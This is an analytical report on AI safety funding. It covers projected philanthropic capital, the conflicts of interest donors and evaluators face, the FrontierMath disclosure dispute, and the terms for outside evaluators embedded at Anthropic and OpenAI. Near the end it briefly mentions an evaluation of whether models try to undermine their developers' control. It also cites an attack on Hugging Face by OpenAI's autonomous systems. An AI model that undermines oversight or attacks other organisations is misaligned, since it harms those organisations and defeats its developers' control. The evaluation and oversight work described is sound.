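Pierre Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tries to work out how much would go to AI safety in the strict sense. He calls his model a scenario and not a forecast. Its central case has four main steps:

1. Start with $221.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation and $78.3 billion for Anthropic's founders. Employees' gifts are left out of the main result.
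2. Assume that both can turn their shares into cash in 2028.
3. Apply a payout rate and a share for AI safety. The founders then provide $3.68 billion a year and the Foundation $3.17 billion.
4. Limit spending to what the field has the people and organisations to use well.

Funding available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level. The field can use only $0.92 billion of it in 2028 and can't use the full amount until 2033.

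Chuzeville's result depends mostly on his third step. His figures imply that about 4.7% of the founders' pool reaches AI safety each year, but only 1.4% of the Foundation's. The founders seem more likely to favour safety, but nobody knows by how much. The Foundation's actual grants for model safety in 2026 were probably tens of millions of dollars.

The limit in the fourth step looks too low. Chuzeville starts from $0.22 billion of AI safety funding in 2025, less than half the narrow count for that year. The narrow count for 2026 is already about $1.5 billion, well above the model's limit on what the field can use in 2028. Some of that money will pay for several years of work, so the comparison isn't exact, but the field appears to be growing faster than the model allows.

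### If AI company shares fell by half

Suppose that shares in Anthropic and OpenAI lost half their value and stayed there, while everything else kept its price.

| Holding | Before | After | Would safety grants have to fall soon? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares, at the end-2025 value | $140 billion | $70 billion | No, $1 billion a year for all causes would be 1.4% of what remained |
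| Anthropic founders' pledges, at the listing price | $112 billion | $56 billion | No grants to cut yet, but future giving would probably shrink |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and match, at the listing price | $66 billion | $33 billion | The same |
| Schmidt's reported stake | $13 billion | $6.5 billion | No, he would lose about 9% of his wealth |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake, at its last public value | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | Probably not |

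Macroscopic relies on its own investments, so its budget might fall unless it sold its Anthropic shares before the crash. SFF's budget would probably fall if Tallinn still has a large stake, since he has linked his giving to his net worth. The AI Safety Fund has already collected its money. Astralis and Beckers have no known holdings that would lose value.

Coefficient Giving's exposure is larger than it appears in the table. Berger said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected influx of AI money. A funder can reasonably spend down its endowment sooner if richer donors are about to arrive. But if the new donors' shares lost most of their value, the funder would have good reason to slow down again, even if it had never owned Anthropic shares.

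A wider fall would also be worse for Coefficient Giving. Coacci puts Moskovitz's fortune at $10 billion and the couple's foundation at another $10 billion. If half of that combined $20 billion were in Meta shares and Meta also fell by half, they would lose $5 billion, or about five years of Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments at the 2026 rate.

Tallinn's point about fast progress is relevant to this example. If shares fell because AI had stalled, safety work might be less necessary, and a smaller budget would do less harm. But they could also fall after a serious AI accident, when outside research might be needed most.

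### Did the safety giving come first?

The established donors can fairly say that they cared about AI safety before they had money in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy made its first grants in the field six years before Anthropic's first funding round, and SFF started two years before. Fortune (2020) reports that Tallinn gave cryptocurrency to Faculty AI, a London company, in 2018 and 2020, worth about $750,000 in total at the time. But his investment company also owned just under 9% of Faculty, so even his early giving wasn't completely separate from his investments.

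This history makes it unlikely that these donors took up AI safety to protect their Anthropic shares, though the shares may still have affected their later choices. The argument is weaker for Schmidt, because the safety grants traced here began in 2023, two years after he invested. The OpenAI Foundation can cite the nonprofit's original mission, but its wealth has always depended on OpenAI.

Several of the donors also fund work that AI companies may not welcome. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could reduce the value of his shares. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published the concerns about Anthropic employees' donations. Longview has also given to Transformer's publisher. These examples show that donors with ties to AI companies can still fund the companies' critics, but they don't show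 how many other critics these donors have turned down.

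## Does a funder's interest change the research it pays for?

Some donors with a stake in AI companies also fund the companies' critics, so a financial interest doesn't settle what a funder will pay for. Evidence that an interest has changed research has to match the way the influence works:

| Route of influence | Example | Evidence that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing topics | A company writes a call for proposals around its own papers | Winners of the grants change subject, while similar researchers who narrowly missed out don't |
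| Setting conditions | A fund pays only for tests of released models | The grant agreements, and the proposals that the rules excluded |
| Controlling access or publication | A company removes evidence from a study before release | A comparison of the full and published versions |
| Caution about the next grant | A researcher softens a conclusion because the money runs out next year | The same researchers' conclusions before, during and after the funding, or an anonymous survey |

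A funder's conditions are the easiest influence to check, because someone usually writes them down. Researchers' caution is the hardest, because nobody has to tell them to soften anything and they may not notice that they have.

Topic choice can distort a field even if every paper is honest. Suppose companies paid for fifty good studies on how to make AI agents follow instructions, but none on whether some agents are too dangerous to deploy. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with any of the fifty papers.

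### Evidence from drug trials

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where manufacturers often pay for trials of their own products. Lundh and colleagues reviewed this evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017 by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research. The review combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

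| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

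A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 other studies favoured the product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues graded the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship could push those results in either direction.

By the usual standards, the sponsored studies were run at least as well as the others. They were no worse at assigning patients to groups or following them up, and they were better at blinding (hiding who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often.

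Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship by the manufacturer leads to more favourable findings. This causal claim rests on non-randomised comparisons, and companies may fund the products that look most promising. That could explain some of the difference in results, but it is a poor explanation for conclusions that don't match the studies' results.

### What carries over to AI safety

A sound experiment can still favour its sponsor, perhaps through the choice of comparison or the wording of the conclusion. Someone who checked only whether an AI safety test worked properly could miss this.

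The size of the effect in drug trials does not carry over to AI safety grants. Researchers usually declare who funded a drug trial, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. AI safety grants are much more varied, and it can be hard to tell which result the funder would prefer. For example, OpenAI could have used almost any clear answer from the weak-supervision study at Washington University in St. Louis.

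An evaluation of a company's own model is the closest match to a drug trial, because a finding that the model is safe helps the company sell it. University research on alignment is more like laboratory science. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* points out that, even in medicine, less is known about how company money affects laboratory science than about how it affects drug trials.

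Donor-funded papers are also an imperfect comparison group. Many donors in AI safety give because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they may find alarming results more convincing than reassuring ones. If company-funded papers were more optimistic than donor-funded papers, either group, or both, could be biased.

### Studies of company money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. They took the well-studied actions of tobacco companies, looked for parallels in technology companies' funding of universities, and argued that both industries used similar strategies. In their account, research money can help a company to:

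- look socially responsible;
- influence universities' events and decisions;
- influence the questions that individual scientists study;
- find receptive academics whom it can use.

This method is good for working out what to look for, but it can't measure how often the strategies succeed, because a company may or may not fund a department for the same reasons as a tobacco company.

The tobacco analogy also fits AI safety less closely. Tobacco companies denied for decades that their product was dangerous, while the heads of several AI companies say publicly that theirs could be. This only partly answers Abdalla and Abdalla, because a company can warn about future models and still prefer to avoid close scrutiny of the one it is selling.

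In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch (2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Company-funded papers became more common and more influential over time. They were also more insular in their citations and more likely to cite recent work. Gnewuch thinks this raises questions about the companies' potential control over research topics.

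Citation counts raise questions about whether a funder's interest changes the research it pays for, but they can't answer them. Companies may choose researchers who would have been widely cited anyway. The data also end a year before the AI Safety Fund and the Superalignment Fast Grants began.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that one in three peer-reviewed papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, had a conflict of interest. The researchers took no position on whether such conflicts are bad in themselves, and they cited earlier work in which company funding was associated with higher research output up to a point, after which the benefits disappeared. Their figure indicates how many researchers company money might influence, but it doesn't measure how many it has influenced.

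No published study appears to compare company-funded AI safety research with independently funded work. There may not yet be enough company-funded work for such a comparison. If half of independent studies reached a conclusion that suited AI companies, and company money raised this share by as much as the Cochrane figure for effectiveness, a standard comparison would need about 200 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 14 traceable Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund's 23 awards total only 37, although one grant can lead to several papers.

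A smaller study could instead look at which proposals a company funds. Independent reviewers could score every application to its grant programme without knowing which had won funding, although only the company has the applications. If the company had turned down an unusual number of highly rated proposals that might embarrass it, that would be fairly strong evidence of influence.

### FrontierMath

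The best-documented dispute over AI company money involves a commissioned product rather than a grant. It also concerns mathematical ability, not safety, so the money would not appear in any of the three counts. But the contract terms are public, which is rare.

FrontierMath, announced by the nonprofit Epoch AI in November 2024, is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. Unpublished problems are valuable because a model can't have memorised the answers from its training data. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch AI found that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of the FrontierMath problems.

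In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on a benchmark. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

The dispute began in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. According to The Decoder, the contractor claimed that more than 60 mathematicians did not know about it even after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most had thought only Epoch AI would use them.

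Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained the arrangement:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
- OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, apart from a set of 50 that was still in preparation. For those it would get only the problems.
- Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
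- Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement and got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement.
- Nothing in the agreement stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

Epoch AI's contract explains why the public didn't know about OpenAI's role, but not why many of the mathematicians didn't know that any AI company was involved.

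OpenAI could see problems that its competitors couldn't. That access doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but outsiders had no good way to check, because the 50-problem set wasn't ready and Epoch AI had not yet verified o3's score. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* argued for a legally binding promise about how OpenAI would use the data, because breaking it would be riskier than breaking "some fuzzy verbal agreement".

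Epoch AI promised to disclose company funding and data access to the public, and to tell future contributors about them before they began. It now publishes a list of its larger donors and clients. When it considers a new partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

Epoch AI has continued to work with OpenAI, and in 2026 the two collaborated on an audit of FrontierMath's data and on a verifier for a new set of open problems. The benchmark has also gained other backers, including Coefficient Giving, which gave $70,000 for improvements, and Schmidt Sciences, which supported a pilot of the open problems.

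The FrontierMath case is good evidence that a funder can control disclosure and access, but weak evidence that OpenAI chose the topic, because Epoch AI had approached several potential funders. Epoch AI's new rules deal with the secrecy, but a funder that has seen the problems still has an advantage even if the terms are published.

### How much do the usual safeguards help?

An outside administrator can stop a company from choosing who receives grants, but the AI Safety Fund lost its own within two years. To preserve this protection, a fund could require in its founding agreement that any replacement also come from outside the industry.

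Pooled funds with their own reviewers, such as the Alignment Project, offer similar protection, but only after someone has chosen the topic of the call for proposals.

Publishing the terms of a grant takes very little effort. A short note in November 2024 on who owned the FrontierMath problems would have prevented much of the later anger and let people decide for themselves how far to trust the o3 score.

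Having several funders probably helps as well. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials (92%) that industry funded alone, and in 85 of the 106 (80%) with mixed funding. Companies may keep their most promising products for trials they fund alone, so shared funding may not account for the whole difference.

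The number of funders can be misleading. Epoch AI lists nine donors who have given it $70,000 or more, but Coefficient Giving has supplied about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations with a stated amount, or roughly 96%. An organisation in that position has good reason to worry about upsetting Coefficient Giving and little reason to fear an AI company.

Some evaluators, including METR, refuse company money. METR also can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. Its founder had earlier written on the Effective Altruism Forum, as elizabethbarnes, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

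The stricter rule could cost METR a lot of money, now that Anthropic's employees have pledged billions of dollars in shares. It still allows free model access, of which METR uses a significant amount, and money from the companies' investors. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences and donors who follow SFF's recommendations, and Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, which METR assesses. Their support is a much weaker tie than a company grant, because neither man can tell METR what to write.

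### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators depend on the companies for access even when they take no money from them.

Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with access similar to that of its staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

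METR published two assessments of Anthropic on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a finding unfavourable to the company.

The second assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

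Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster (White 2026). Anthropic would not give the information to the committee either, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

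METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it, so the redactions don't show that METR's conclusions are biased. But nobody else can check whether METR read the evidence correctly, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Not every assessment has this problem. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

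OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo and Transluce have published many of their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details from Apollo.

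| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
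| Other limits on publication | Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| What the assessor may reveal | How redactions affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something | How redactions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so people with the power to stop a release would learn of a serious problem in an unreleased model, but the public would not learn of it from Transluce. The AI Safety Fund's restriction to released models has a similar effect.

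Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx also said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

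Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI is paying for the work, it is making an ordinary purchase.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. A delay until after a model's release would be much worse, because customers and regulators would get the warning too late to act on it.

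### Work that needs the companies

Companies can reasonably reply that some of this work would be impossible without them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Such late testing could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, such as the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. A model can also do damage inside the company long before its public release, and some of the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Outsiders cannot study these things without the company's consent, however much funding they have.

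OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered subjects including deception, laboratory biology and cyberattacks.

The argument is weaker for money than for access. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR has worked with five AI companies without accepting their funding. If donors pay the salaries, an evaluator can have access to a company without relying on it for income. The disadvantage is that charitable money then pays for tests that help some very rich companies manage their own risks.

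Company money is more useful where donors are unwilling to pay. Epoch AI approached several other potential funders before turning to OpenAI, so its FrontierMath benchmark might have been smaller or come later without the OpenAI contract.

Caution is still warranted when an evaluator refuses payment. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI while it writes its first findings, much as a researcher might with a funder before the next grant. Its promise to publish which requests OpenAI refused should help. Having someone other than the company choose the evaluators would be a stronger protection, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own.
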